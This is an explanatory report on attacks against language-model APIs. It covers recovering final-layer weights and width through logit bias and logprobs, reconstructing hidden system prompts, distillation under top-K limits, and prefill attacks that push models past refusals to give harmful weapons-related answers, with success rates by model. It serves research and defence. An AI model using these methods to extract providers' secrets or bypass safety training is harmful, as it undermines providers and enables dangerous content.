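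With five places in the list and one taken by the reference token, each request reveals four logits relative to that of $R$. A vocabulary of 100,000 therefore takes 25,000 requests for a single prompt. Relative logits are enough, because subtracting the same number from every entry in a list still leaves the lists in a subspace of at most $h$ dimensions. Finding only the width takes fewer requests, because the caller needs only slightly more than $h$ tokens from each list. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests further by having the model write several tokens per request and reading the logprobs at each position.

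### What the measurements cost

OpenAI approved the tests in advance and later confirmed the recovered widths of all five models. It asked the researchers not to publish the widths of the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in commercial use.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
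| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The estimates are for layers that the researchers chose not to extract, to keep the weights secure. They did extract the layer for ada and babbage, with a typical error below 0.0007. OpenAI's confirmation makes this better evidence than tests on open-weight models alone, because it shows that the method worked through a real interface, with its limits and rounding.

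The collected logprobs also suggest that ada and babbage use LayerNorm, a common way to rescale the hidden state just before the final layer. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries, which removes one dimension and causes a drop in the last of the large singular values. Both models showed this drop.

### Recovering logits without logprobs

If an interface accepts a bias but returns only text, the caller can search for the bias at which the reply changes. With greedy decoding, the toy model opens with a refusal when the bias on the compliant opener is 4.9 and with compliance when it is 5.1, so the gap is close to 5. Each request halves the remaining range. *Language Model Inversion* (2023), a paper on reconstructing hidden prompts, had already described this search. Carlini and colleagues improved on it by changing the biases of many tokens at once. The token returned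 must have had the highest biased score, so one reply rules out many possible combinations of scores.

They compared the methods by how precisely each recovered the logits and how many requests it needed per logit. Each additional bit of precision halves the error.

| Method | Logprobs returned | Bits of precision | Requests per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a reference token | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
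| Five logits per request | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias restricted to 0 or −1 | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Search on one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Search on many tokens at once | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Improved search on many tokens | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Recovering five logits per request should have been the fastest method, but it magnifies rounding errors, so it needed repeated requests and was less precise. More importantly for a provider, the best method without logprobs took about 15 times as many requests as the best method with them, but still recovered 18 bits of precision.

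A better search could not reduce the number of requests much further. If the caller can bias 300 tokens at a time, each reply has at most about 300 possible outcomes, or a little over 8 bits of information. Carlini and colleagues calculate from this that 18 bits of precision requires at least about three requests per logit, assuming logits are spread evenly over a range of 100. Real logits are not spread evenly, so the true minimum may be lower.

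### What the method leaves hidden

The attack does not recover any layer before the final one. In a model with 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final layer holds about 6% of the parameters. A caller who knows it still cannot run the model without the earlier layers, which turn text into hidden states.

The rank argument does not work for those layers, because nonlinear operations separate them. For example, the pairs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) span one dimension, because each is the other multiplied by −1. A common nonlinear operation replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns these pairs into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which span two dimensions. After such an operation, an attacker can no longer infer the number of independent inputs from the number of independent outputs. In a post that accompanied the paper, Carlini and colleagues write that even one nonlinearity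 would break the attack, and that a direct extension to the whole model is unlikely to work.

The paper also identifies no immediate practical consequence of knowing the final layer. A model's width usually rises with its number of parameters, so knowing the width gives a competitor a clue about the model's size, and the recovered weights might help later attacks. But the paper leaves open whether this kind of model stealing is a greater threat than distillation, which needs only ordinary replies. The attack mattered mainly because it was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a deployed transformer.

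### The case for letting outsiders measure

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently reached the same low-rank result but drew a different conclusion from it. They call the subspace that contains all of a model's outputs the model's image. This structure remains detectable after softmax and the logarithm. If a caller subtracts the average logprob from every entry in a full list, the resulting vectors also lie in a subspace of at most $h$ dimensions.

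In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. OpenAI's interface returned slightly different values for identical requests, apparently because several copies of the model were running, so they had to work out which copy had answered each request. The singular values of the outputs dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they estimated the model's width at 4,096, reasoning that widths are traditionally powers of two and that corrupted outputs could only have raised the count. They added that most known models of that width have around 7 billion parameters.

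This estimate is much less reliable than those of Carlini and colleagues, which OpenAI checked. Widths are often not powers of two. For example, babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, and two of the first Llama models have widths of 5,120 and 6,656. A width of 4,608, which is nine times 512, would fit the measurement even if no outputs were corrupted. The parameter count is even less reliable, because a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token could be much larger in total.

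Finlayson and colleagues base their case for accountability on the model's image rather than on the exact number. The image acts as a signature because two models are very unlikely to share one by chance. They tested this on successive training snapshots of Pythia-70M, and an output from one snapshot fitted that snapshot's image but not the images of the snapshots just before and after it. A customer who measured a closed model at intervals could therefore tell what sort of change its provider had made. If the logits change but the image does not, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only earlier layers. A new image suggests that the provider retrained the model with the final layer included.

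The same test could show that a company is selling access to someone else's open-weight model in breach of its licence, even if the company has added a hidden prompt. A match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of a match doesn't rule it out, because a company could avoid one by fine-tuning the model slightly. The snapshots also show how sensitive the signature is, which makes it less useful to auditors. They could use it to detect that a model has changed, but not to tell whether the change affects anyone.

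Finlayson and colleagues conclude that the benefits to customers outweigh the harm to providers, and that companies need not change their interfaces. They argue that knowing the width does not let a competitor copy the model, and that full outputs only make known threats, such as the recovery of hidden prompts, cheaper. Their argument about the width is reasonable, but the one about full outputs is less convincing, because a large enough fall in cost can make a theoretical threat practical, and their own work helps reduce the cost. Once someone has measured a model's image, about 4,096 logprobs are enough to calculate all 100,000 for a new prompt, and that person can publish the image for others to use.

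### Possible defences and what they cost

Removing logit bias would stop both groups' methods, but Finlayson and colleagues thought it could seriously reduce an interface's usefulness. Developers use logit bias to ban words, to keep a reply within a fixed set of labels and to imitate fine-tuning. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026), for example, adapts a closed model by learning a fixed set of biases for the vocabulary, without access to the weights.

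Carlini and colleagues also propose a milder change, replacing logit bias with a block-list, so that callers can forbid tokens but not raise or lower them by degrees. They expect this to prevent the attack, but it protects the logits only if the provider reports logprobs from before the ban, or none at all. Forbidding a token shifts its probability onto the others. In the toy example, forbidding the compliant opener would raise the refusal opener's logprob from −0.0101 to −0.0034, and a caller could calculate the forbidden token's probability from that rise. A caller could also forbid every token in the reported list and read the logprobs of the tokens that replace them.

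Refusing only requests that combine logit bias and logprobs leaves each feature available separately, so users lose less. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would make their attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had already restricted a similar combination. Until 2023, callers could have the interface repeat a prompt along with the logprobs of its tokens. OpenAI then blocked using the two options together but still allowed each alone.

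Adding noise to the logits makes the recovered weights less accurate, but it also makes the model less useful. The noise has to stay the same when a caller repeats a request, or averaging would remove it. Quantization, the common practice of storing weights at low precision to save memory, does not provide this protection. The attack recovered the same width from Llama-7B with the same number of requests whether the weights were stored at 16, 8 or 4 bits.

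A provider could instead limit the number of biased requests per prompt, so that no caller collects enough logits from any one prompt. The limit would have to be unrelated to the model's width, or it would reveal that width. Callers could also divide the work among several accounts, so the provider would have to pool records of all its customers' requests, which raises privacy problems. Automatically detecting suspicious patterns would avoid a fixed limit, but Carlini and colleagues note that earlier systems of this kind have often been easy to evade.

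The remaining options alter the model. At little expense, a provider could mislead callers about the model's width by adding false directions to the final layer and filling them with random numbers too small to affect the replies. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, appear to have 1,024. An architecture without the low-rank bottleneck would remove the weakness, but the provider would have to train a new model.

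### What Google and OpenAI changed

According to their post, Carlini and colleagues had the idea in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial interfaces. They built a working version in November and notified the affected companies in December. The researchers waited to publish until both Google and OpenAI had changed their interfaces, Google after the standard 90-day disclosure period and OpenAI on March 3, 2024.

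Both companies limited the combined use of bias and logprobs. At OpenAI, the bias stopped affecting the reported logprobs. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a developer reported that a bias still changed the reply but not the listed logprobs. The developer had been using large biases to restrict the list to a few chosen tokens, which no longer worked. Another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, dates the change to about March 4 and mentions that callers could now see 20 logprobs instead of 5. These reports are informal, but they agree with the researchers' account. The change protects the weights but does not make refusals harder to bypass, because a caller can still use a bias to make a compliant opening likely.

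Anthropic had nothing to fix, because its interface had never accepted a logit bias. Carlini and colleagues take this as evidence that small interface decisions can determine whether an attack is possible.

### Recovery after the change

The two companies made recovery more expensive but not impossible, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge. Their factor of ten would raise the cost of finding gpt-3.5-turbo-1106's width from $800 to roughly $8,000, which a company or a well-funded research group could afford. More than a year later, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still described OpenAI's interface as open to this kind of search. The caller records the logprob of the most probable token and finds the smallest bias that makes another token replace it. Subtracting that bias from the recorded logprob gives the other token's logprob,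 which in the toy example is −0.01 − 5, or −5.01.

Finlayson and colleagues estimated that, without logprobs, one full output would take 800,000 requests and the whole image of a model like gpt-3.5-turbo would cost $16,384, compared with $410 with logprobs. Both figures without logprobs look too low because they allow only eight requests per token. That matches a search that divides the range by ten each time. A search that halves the range needs about 27 requests per token for the assumed precision, which would raise the cost of the image to around $54,000. The improved search of Carlini and colleagues needs far fewer requests but is less precise.

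Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, carried out the full recovery on a very small model, with 260,000 parameters, a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a width of 64. They extracted its output layer by observing only which token it chose under each set of biases, and they used rounding effects to recover a constant that ideal logprobs do not reveal. Each prompt took about 14,300 token choices, and they needed at least 72 prompts to identify the width. They ran the model on their own server, so the experiment shows that the full method works but gives little indication of its price on a large commercial model.

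Even removing logit bias would not completely hide the model's width. When Finlayson and colleagues considered that defence in 2024, they knew of no way to recover full outputs without a bias. In *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026), Ellis, Wang and colleagues estimated the width from a single logprob per reply, that of the token the model produced. They sampled thousands of prompts repeatedly until many of the same tokens had appeared for each prompt, then applied the rank argument to the filled-in table of logprobs.

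Ellis and colleagues' estimates of model width were wrong by 23% on average across 32 open-weight models. They were exact for four models and within 10% for twelve. Reaching an error of 30% or less took 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a logit-bias attack, and the budgets were hundreds of billions of tokens per model. Ellis and colleagues recovered no weights, so withdrawing logit bias would still protect the final layer from their method, but an attacker could still use a very large number of tokens to roughly estimate a model's width.

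## What log-probabilities reveal about prompts, model internals and behaviour

A model's final layer is the same for every request, but its hidden state depends on the text it has processed, including any part the caller cannot see. Many products place a hidden system prompt before the customer's message, and its owner may consider it a trade secret or have put private information in it. Because the hidden state determines the logprobs, someone who collects enough of them may be able to reconstruct the prompt.

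### Reconstructing a hidden prompt

Morris, Zhao and colleagues introduced this task in *Language Model Inversion*. They first tested whether the next-token distribution keeps traces of much earlier text. In 100 Wikipedia passages, they replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym and measured how the model's predictions changed. Far from the replaced word, the KL divergence could fall almost to zero, because it mainly reflects the most likely tokens. A bit-by-bit comparison of the probabilities still showed differences. In the toy example, two hidden prompts might both give the refusal opener a probability of 0.990 but give the third token 0.0025 and 0.0021 respectively. The logprobs would then differ even though the reply would almost always start the same way.

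The researchers then trained an inverter, a separate model with 222 million parameters, on a collection of 2.33 million prompts. It was trained to reconstruct each prompt from the probability that Llama 2 7B gave to each of its 32,000 tokens at a single position. On prompts held back from training, it recovered 26.6% word for word from the base model and 23.4% from the chat version. Many of its errors were near misses, such as turning a question about John Steinbeck and the Nobel Prize into one about J.D. Salinger and the Pulitzer. A similar inverter trained on sampled replies recovered no prompts exactly.

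A top-K limit is a good defence against this particular method. When the researchers kept only the most probable tokens, reconstruction stayed poor until they restored almost the whole distribution. An attacker who can see 20 logprobs would therefore need logit bias to obtain the rest, which takes many thousands of requests for each prompt.

### Fewer logprobs at more positions

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues reduced that cost in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* by using the same low-rank structure that exposes the final layer. If $W_i$ is the row of the final layer for token $i$, and $r$ is a reference token, then:

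$$\log P(i) - \log P(r) = (W_i - W_r)\,g(s)$$

Each difference is one linear equation in the $h$ numbers of the hidden state, so about $h$ differences, for a fixed set of tokens, carry as much information as the full list. The attacker doesn't need to know $W$, because the inverter learns from the differences directly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers estimated that the attacker needs around 4,600 logprobs per position instead of 100,277. An attacker could therefore read 21 positions with fewer logprobs than one position required before.

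Reading more positions helps because a model tends to echo its prompt as it replies, so some prompt words can be recovered only several tokens into the answer. The table shows the share of prompts that each of three methods recovered exactly from Llama 2 7B Chat.

| What the inverter reads | General instructions (%) | Programming prompts (%) | Anthropic's helpful and harmless prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
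| All logprobs at one position (2023) | 23.4 | 8.2 | 6.6 |
| Text replies only (2024) | 21.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| About $h$ logprobs at each of 64 positions (2025) | 51.1 | 60.5 | 13.0 |

The inverters had trained on prompts like those in the first column, so the other two columns are a better test of how they handle unfamiliar prompts. Results were also weaker on a newer model, Llama 3 Instruct, where the 2025 method recovered 32.6% of general instructions with 32 positions.

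System prompts are the most obvious target, but they were much harder to recover than general instructions. On two collections of system prompts, the inverter's token F1 score, which combines the share of its tokens that were correct with the share of the true tokens it found, was 38.3% and 34.1%, compared with 88.9% on general instructions. Fine-tuning on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 50.7% and 43.7%. That could be enough to show what a system prompt is about, but the recovered text would still differ greatly from the original.

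Nazir and colleagues' method is relatively inexpensive, as they claim, for inverting one prompt, but the inverter must first be trained on outputs from the model it will attack. They could train cheaply on about 2 million prompts because the models were open-weight. At 16 positions and 4,600 logprobs per position, the same training set would require about 147 billion logprobs from a closed model. Training on one model and attacking another worked poorly. An inverter trained on Llama 2 7B Chat had a token F1 of 37.7% on Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 61.0% for the text-only inverter. The researchers acknowledge that removing logit bias would block their attack.

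### Recovering prompts from text alone

Hiding logprobs removes the richest source of information about a prompt, but the reply can still reveal something about it. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes two situations where this matters. A company at the end of a chain of AI services may see only one output generated from someone else's prompt, while the user of a web service can send many messages to a model with the same hidden system prompt and collect the replies.

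Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, address the first case by training a new model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. For training data, they had the target model write a 256-token passage starting from each token in its vocabulary, then reversed the passages. After fine-tuning on 400 prompts and their replies, the new model could propose a prompt from a single reply.

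The researchers report an exact-match score of 64.8% on 100 test prompts for the small chat model Qwen3-0.6B. This score may count matching tokens. If the other scores have their usual meaning, it can't be the share of prompts recovered word for word, because each perfect recovery has a token F1 of 100%. The average F1 would then be at least 64.8%, but they report 63.6%. The exact-match score fell to 17% for replies from Llama 2 7B Chat. A measure of similar meaning stayed high, at 84% compared with 86% for Qwen, but Nazir and colleagues had dropped this kind of measure because it gives high scores to nearly everything.

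So there is still little evidence that one text reply is enough to reconstruct a prompt exactly. An attacker who can talk to the system can also simply ask for the prompt. Suhail and colleagues cite earlier work in which such simple text-based attacks revealed system prompts in deployed models. Withdrawing logprobs therefore makes hidden prompts harder to recover, but a provider still cannot treat them as secret.

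### Details of an image in the logits of a yes-or-no answer

Recovering one fact about a hidden input takes fewer logits than recovering its full text. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed images to three open-weight vision models with 7 to 11 billion parameters and asked whether a certain object was present. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the image from the logits of the one-word answer.

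The two logits for "yes" and "no" mostly carried information that affected the answer, such as whether noise had degraded the image. If the question was about a blue sphere, classifiers given longer lists of logits could also reliably predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned. They could predict something about other objects in the scene, but less reliably. Most of these longer lists exceeded the 20 logprobs that interfaces have typically returned.

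The caller usually supplied the image, so they learn nothing new from this. The risk arises when one party provides the input and another reads the logprobs, for example when a service lets customers query confidential files but filters the text of the answers.

### The numerical format of the logits

Logprobs also contain traces of how the provider runs the model. Computers store numbers with limited precision, and companies often use shorter formats to save memory and time. Between 1 and 2, 32-bit FP32 can represent more than 8 million values, and 16-bit BF16 only 128. Logits stored in BF16 therefore lie on a coarse grid. Softmax hides this grid by subtracting the same high-precision constant from every logit.

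*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows how to recover the grid. The toy model's logits are the whole numbers 6, 1, 0 and −1. Its logprobs are −0.010, −5.010, −6.010 and −7.010, and adding 6.010 to each turns all four back into whole numbers. Adding 7.010 would also work, so the true constant can remain uncertain, but the spacing of the grid is clear.

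For a real model, the researchers try each format, starting with the coarsest. BF16 has 65,536 possible values, so the first logprob leaves at most 65,536 candidates for the constant. Each further logprob rules out the candidates that would give its logit a value the format can't represent. If any candidate fits all 20 logprobs, the logits are probably in that format. A coincidence is extremely unlikely when the formats differ a lot, because a BF16 value has only about a 1 in 32 chance of also fitting an 8-bit format, and all 20 would have to fit.

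The method needs only the logprobs from one single-token request, which the researchers repeated with 100 prompts per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo appeared to use FP32 logits on every prompt. GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models appeared to use BF16, with 97% to 100% of prompts in agreement, and two Gemini 2.0 models appeared to use FP32. No provider confirmed these results. They apply only to the logits as they enter the softmax, because a model can use different formats in different layers, and any high-precision rescaling of the logits would make a coarser format look like FP32.

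This leak is minor, since a competitor gains little from knowing the format. It might be more useful to a customer checking whether a provider has quietly switched to a cheaper way of running the model. Providers can easily stop the leak by adding random noise to the logprobs or by not returning alternatives to the chosen token.

Logit bias can reveal logit values even when the interface returns no logprobs. Chen and Gong exploit floating-point rounding. The gaps between floating-point numbers widen at each power of two, so adding a bias rounds logits differently on either side of such a boundary. By watching which token the model picks, they can recover a pair of logits exactly in at most 52 token choices, if the server uses 32-bit arithmetic and they roughly know the logits' range. An adaptive version worked on all 128 test inputs for Qwen3-0.6B with each of three common serving programs.

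Researchers can also estimate a model's depth and total size from its response times and factual knowledge. Ellis and colleagues combined their estimate of a model's width with the time it took to return its first token, which depends on both width and number of layers. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were wrong by about 53% on average. They also describe a 2026 method that requires only text and estimates a model's size from how many obscure factual questions it can answer, since storing more facts takes more parameters. Hiding logprobs would interfere with the first method, which relies on the width estimate, but not with the second.

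### Memorised training data

Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which can expose private information or infringe copyright. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, measure this risk by the number of attempts an attacker would need. A model has an inextractability level of $b$ if producing any protected passage of a given length takes at least $2^b$ attempts on average:

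$$b = -\log_2 \left(\max_z \, p_z\right)$$

Here $p_z$ is the highest probability of producing passage $z$ in a single attempt. The passage of *The Great Gatsby* that Llama reproduced about one time in seven would limit $b$ to about 2.8.

The attacker may be able to choose the sampling settings, so the researchers look for the attacker's best case over all of them. A token that ranks third cannot have a probability above one third, because two others are at least as probable. An attacker who keeps only the top three tokens and sets a very high temperature can get close to that limit. The chance of producing a whole passage is therefore at most the product of $1/r_t$, where $r_t$ is the rank of the correct token at position $t$. If 47 tokens of a 50-token passage rank first and three rank second, the limit is one in eight.

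Liu and colleagues applied this measure to book text and Llama-3.1-8B. They counted a passage as extractable if they estimated that extracting it would take at most $2^{32}$ (about 4.3 billion) attempts, a limit that is very generous to the attacker. In the original model, 20% of passages were extractable. Further training, including a step designed to discourage verbatim copying, cut this to 0.4%, and restricting the interface as well reduced it to 0.03%.

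The last reduction is weaker evidence for hiding logprobs than it seems. The estimate uses the limit of $1/r_t$ only for tokens among the $m$ whose probabilities the interface reveals, and the model's ordinary probability for the rest. The ordinary probability is never higher than the limit, so a smaller $m$ can only lower the estimated risk, but hiding a probability does not change what the model writes. To prevent the optimal attack, a provider would have to restrict the sampling settings. Even then, if every token of a passage ranks first, greedy decoding will reproduce the passage on the first attempt without logprobs.

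### What a top-K list leaves undetermined

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, and logprobs let the student see how the teacher ranked the alternatives as well as which token it chose. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, work out how much a top-K list leaves unknown about a single next-token distribution. They consider every distribution that would produce the same list, and ask how far apart two of them can be. Their measure is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common:

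$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |P(i) - Q(i)|$$

If the interface returns ordinary logprobs, the listed probabilities are known exactly. Two candidate distributions can differ only in how they divide the remaining probability, the hidden tail, among the other tokens. The greatest possible distance is therefore the size of that tail, provided there are enough hidden tokens to divide it in two completely different ways, as there are in a typical vocabulary:

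$$t = 1 - \sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} P(i)$$

With the top two tokens of the toy example listed, the tail, or the total probability of all the other tokens, is 0.0034. Even if one candidate distribution gave all of it to the third token and another gave it all to the fourth, they would be only 0.0034 apart. If the model is confident enough, a provider can hide the probabilities of 100,000 tokens and still leave almost no uncertainty about the distribution.

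The ambiguity is much larger if the interface returns raw logits, because the caller does not know the total that softmax divides by. Every hidden token could have a logit as high as the lowest one listed, $\tau$. The paper's main theorem gives the greatest distance for a vocabulary of $V$ tokens:

$$U_K = \frac{(V-K)\,e^{\tau}}{\sum_{i \in \text{top-}K} e^{z_i} + (V-K)\,e^{\tau}}$$

For a version of Qwen3-0.6B with a 151,936-token vocabulary, $U_{20}$ averaged 0.908 and the hidden tail averaged 0.176. The relevant figure is 0.176 because the commercial interfaces discussed so far return ordinary logprobs, so a top-20 limit protects much less of the distribution than one might infer from the main theorem. Both figures also apply to each position separately, and Nie and colleagues accept that an attacker could reduce the uncertainty by combining positions, for example by using the low-rank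 structure of the logits.

### Why skill does not follow distribution error

A student that matches the teacher's distribution closely may still fail to learn what makes the teacher valuable. To test this, Nie and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on school mathematics, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%, and then tried to pass the new skill to a copy of the original model. They count the share of the gain that the student acquires:

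$$\text{skill recovered} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - 4.0}{44.6 - 4.0}$$

The table compares this with how much each method reduced the KL divergence from the teacher on ordinary encyclopedia text, relative to a student trained without a teacher.

| What the student learned from | Training prompts | Reduction in divergence (%) | Skill recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K values, simple matching | Encyclopedia | −14 | 27.8 |
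| Top-K values, with constraints on hidden tokens | Encyclopedia | 60 | 7.2 |
| All logits | Encyclopedia | 97 | 15.3 |
| Top-K values | Mathematics | 98 | 11.8 |
| All logits | Mathematics | 99 | 56.5 |
| The teacher's written solutions | Mathematics | Not comparable | 96.1 |

Training on encyclopedia text with no teacher recovered 8.4%, and some of the top-K methods did little or no better. The simple matching method made the overall distribution worse but recovered more of the skill than the closer match in the second row. The researchers attribute this to the simple method preserving the teacher's first choice more often (81.0% of the time, compared with 75.9%) while distorting the improbable tokens. The accuracy test used greedy decoding, where only the first choice counts.

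Written solutions worked best because solving a mathematics problem takes a chain of steps. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions for positions in the question gets no examples of how the teacher continues from one step of its own solution to the next. For programming, by contrast, hiding the tail gave no protection, since top-K values recovered 46.3% of the skill and all logits 44.4%. Generated answers again recovered all of it.

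These experiments used one small model family, and the student started from the same base as the teacher, which makes copying easier. The top-K rows also describe a customer who sees logprobs but no replies. Commercial customers always get the reply, so the comparison between text alone and text with logits is more relevant to them. Adding logit matching to the written solutions, along with some encyclopedia text, raised the student's accuracy from 43.0% to 45.7%. On this evidence, logprobs add little for a distiller who already has the text.

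### Distillation campaigns against a model without logprobs

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling its Claude models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, replacements for politically sensitive replies |
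| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Such requests would produce the kind of worked solution that transferred best in the experiments of Nie and colleagues. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

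The figures come from Anthropic, which says it was harmed, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure indicators, in some cases confirmed by other companies that had seen the same activity. It did not publish those records or measure how much the rival models improved. It also used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, and objects to the false accounts and breaches of its terms.

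Claude's interface returns no logprobs, as Liu and colleagues note in their survey of providers. If Anthropic's account is right, its competitors still sent millions of requests to get the text alone. Withholding logprobs did not prevent their campaigns, and at most it made each exchange somewhat less informative. Limits on how much of a model's reasoning callers can see more directly restrict what these companies wanted.

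Anthropic has concentrated on accounts and patterns of use. It has built classifiers to detect coordinated traffic and requests for reasoning, tightened checks on the types of account most often abused, and begun sharing technical indicators with other companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's replies less useful for training without making them worse for customers. This is difficult because a single distillation request can look like ordinary work. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

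## Prefill: letting the caller write the start of the reply

A caller who can prefill a reply needs neither logprobs nor logit bias. The probability of a harmful reply is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. With prefill, the caller supplies the first $k$ tokens and the model starts writing at token $k+1$, so the first factor becomes 1. Suppose the toy model gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after its compliant opener. Since that opener has a probability of 0.0067, about 0.6% of ordinary replies are harmful, but 90% of prefilled ones are. If training had cut the second factor to 5%, prefill would raise the share of harmful replies only from 0.03% to 5%. A prefill attack therefore tests the second factor almost directly, and shallow alignment barely changes that factor.

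### Uses that structured outputs can and cannot replace

Anthropic's guide, which dates from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, recommends prefill for role play as well as for starting a data object without an introductory sentence. The developer starts replies with the character's name, which helps the model stay in character over a long conversation. Prefill can also determine the content of an answer. In the guide's sample code, a user asks for the model's favourite colour, and the prefilled opening already gives green as the answer, so the model only has to supply a reason.

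Structured outputs are a good replacement for prefill in formatting, and they enforce the format better because a schema constrains every token until the data object is complete. A prefilled brace only starts the object, and the model can still break the format later. Structured outputs also prevent an introductory sentence before the data, since it would be invalid under the schema. They help less with prose, because a schema can require a text field but the model may still open that text with a pleasantry. A schema can't keep a character's voice either, so a developer without prefill has to rely on describing the character in the system prompt, which doesn't fix any of the reply's words.

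### 23 kinds of prefill against 50 open-weight models

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published what they describe as the largest study of prefill attacks to date. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers on ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that mostly concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they tried five variants of each of 23 kinds of prefill, or 115 attempts in total. An uncensored open-weight model wrote most of the prefills, so an attacker would need little skill to produce similar ones. They did not adapt any of the 23 kinds to a particular model.

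Two automated judges assessed each reply. A safety model from OpenAI rated how much the reply would help someone cause harm, from 0 to 5. The other judge, from the developer of the Qwen models, gave a yes-or-no verdict. An attempt counted as a success only if the rating was at least 4 and the verdict was yes. The judges' input excluded the prefill, so words the attacker had written could not make a reply count as harmful.

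The study reports two success rates. Let $S(r,a)$ be 1 if any of the five variants of prefill kind $a$ succeeded on request $r$, and 0 otherwise. With $R$ as the set of requests, the rates are:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} S(r,a), \qquad \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} \max_a S(r,a)$$

$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{best}}$ is the success rate of an attacker who knows which kind of prefill works best on the model and uses it for every request. $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ is the success rate of an attacker who tries all 23 kinds on each request and succeeds if any of them works.

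Among the large recent models, the most effective single kind of prefill succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and more than 90% of requests to Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS and the instruction-following version of Qwen3-Next. With all 23 kinds available, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model. The most resistant model, the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next, still gave harmful answers to 75% of requests.

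For comparison, the researchers sent each request 115 times without a prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests this way, so prefill added fairly little to what repetition alone achieved. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next were the most likely to refuse without a prefill, so their high rates with one are much better evidence of a weakness specific to prefill.

Larger models were not generally safer. Within most families, $\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{any}}$ was similar at every size, and in one line of Qwen reasoning models the larger versions were more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that training data and alignment methods matter more than parameter count.

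Success depended heavily on what the prefill contained. Averaged over six leading models, the three most effective kinds of prefill succeeded on 67% to 74% of requests. A general expression of agreement succeeded on only 19.6%, and one that named the subject of the request on 47.1%. Prefills that scrambled the text did badly. One of the three best kinds worked on 96.1% of requests to one model but 11.7% to another. A safety test that uses only one stock opening can therefore greatly underestimate how vulnerable a model is.

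### Reasoning models and tailored prefills

If a model reasons before it answers, an attacker can place a prefill at the start of the reasoning or at the start of the final answer. Struppek and colleagues found that some newer models resisted general prefills in the reasoning stage, but that tailoring the prefill to the particular model restored much of the attack's success.

| Model | Attack | Success rate (%) |
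|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Any of 23 kinds, in the reasoning stage | 25 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Any of 23 kinds, with the reasoning stage left empty | At least 99 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | One tailored kind | 92.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Best single general kind | 32.4 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | Any of 23 kinds | 75 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | One tailored kind | 54.8 |
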